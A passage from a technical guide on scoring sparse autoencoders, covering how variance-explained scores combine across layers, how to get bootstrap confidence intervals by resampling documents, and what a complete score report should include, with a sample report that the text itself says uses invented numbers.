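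| Second | 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Third | 100 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Concatenated | 111 | 0.933 | 0.935 |
| Plain average | | 0.783 | 0.850 |

Halving the error at the first layer barely changes the concatenated score. That score is still useful for checking training if the loss sums raw squared errors over the layers, since both then measure the same error. If training first rescales every layer to equal variance, the concatenated score on the rescaled data equals the plain average of the layers' scores. When the layers differ as much as they do here, a paper should report each layer's score separately.

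### An interval from resampling documents

The FVE would be slightly different on another sample of text. Resampling the evaluation documents, a method known as the bootstrap, estimates by how much:

1. For each document j, compute its squared error Eⱼ and its sum of squared distances from the overall mean, Vⱼ.
2. Draw as many documents as the evaluation set contains, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
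3. Compute 1 − ΣEⱼ / ΣVⱼ for the drawn documents.
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the interval.

None of this requires running the models again if the code keeps the four totals for each document. It can then compute Vⱼ as Σ‖x‖² − 2μ·Σx + nⱼ‖μ‖², with both sums over the nⱼ tokens of document j. For 2,000 documents and 4,096 coordinates, the stored sums take about 66 MB. Strictly, each draw should have its own mean, but with this many documents the difference is negligible.

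Resampling single tokens would make the interval too narrow, because tokens from the same document tend to be similarly easy or hard to reconstruct. If each document has 128 tokens and the relevant correlation between them is 0.05, the variance of the score is 1 + 127 × 0.05 = 7.35 times what it would be for independent tokens, so the correct interval is 2.7 times as wide. Even an interval from resampled documents can be unreliable if a few documents contain most of the variance, which is another reason to score massive activations separately.

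A comparison of two SAEs should use the same sampled documents for both and include a confidence interval for the difference in their scores. Some samples are harder for every SAE, and this shared variation largely cancels in the difference.

If the evaluation code only returns a final score, you can run it on several random samples of text. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* gives a rule for five runs on one SAE. Two SAEs scored once each differ reliably, at the 95% level, if the gap between their scores is at least 3.93 times the standard deviation of the five scores. With a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, the gap would have to be at least about 0.4 points.

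Neither method accounts for variation between training runs. Estimating that variation requires training several SAEs from different random seeds. The two methods also can't show how well the SAE would do on a different kind of text.

### What to report

With invented numbers, a complete report of the score could read:

> On the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the SAE (L0 = 60) has a pooled centred FVE of 0.842 (95% interval 0.838–0.846, from resampling documents). We used 2,000 held-out OpenWebText documents, cut to 128 tokens, and excluded padding and the beginning-of-text token. We computed the score on activations in their original units, relative to the mean of the scored activations. The mean share m is 0.35, the per-token FVE is 0.81, and the squared error per token (summed over coordinates) is 158.

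Readers can use the three numbers in the last sentence to convert the score to an uncentred FVE. Dividing the squared error of 158 by the FVU of 0.158 gives a variance of 1,000 per token, and dividing that by 1 − m gives a mean squared length of 1,538. The uncentred FVE is therefore 1 − 158/1,538 = 0.897. Readers can also compare the squared error directly with results from papers that report only an MSE on the same activations.

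The per-token FVE is needed only for comparison with older results that used it, such as SAEBench scores from early 2025. The four totals aren't enough to compute it, because it depends on every token's distance from the mean, so the code needs a second pass or saved activations. For comparison with centred-residual scores, the code can also add up the residuals and report the squared length of their mean.

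Authors who take the score from a library should give the function's name and the library's version. *SAE Bench* provides a branch of its code, `stable_paper_version`, that pins the versions of all dependencies so that others can reproduce the paper's results. If authors also release their evaluation script, readers can run the tests on it themselves.
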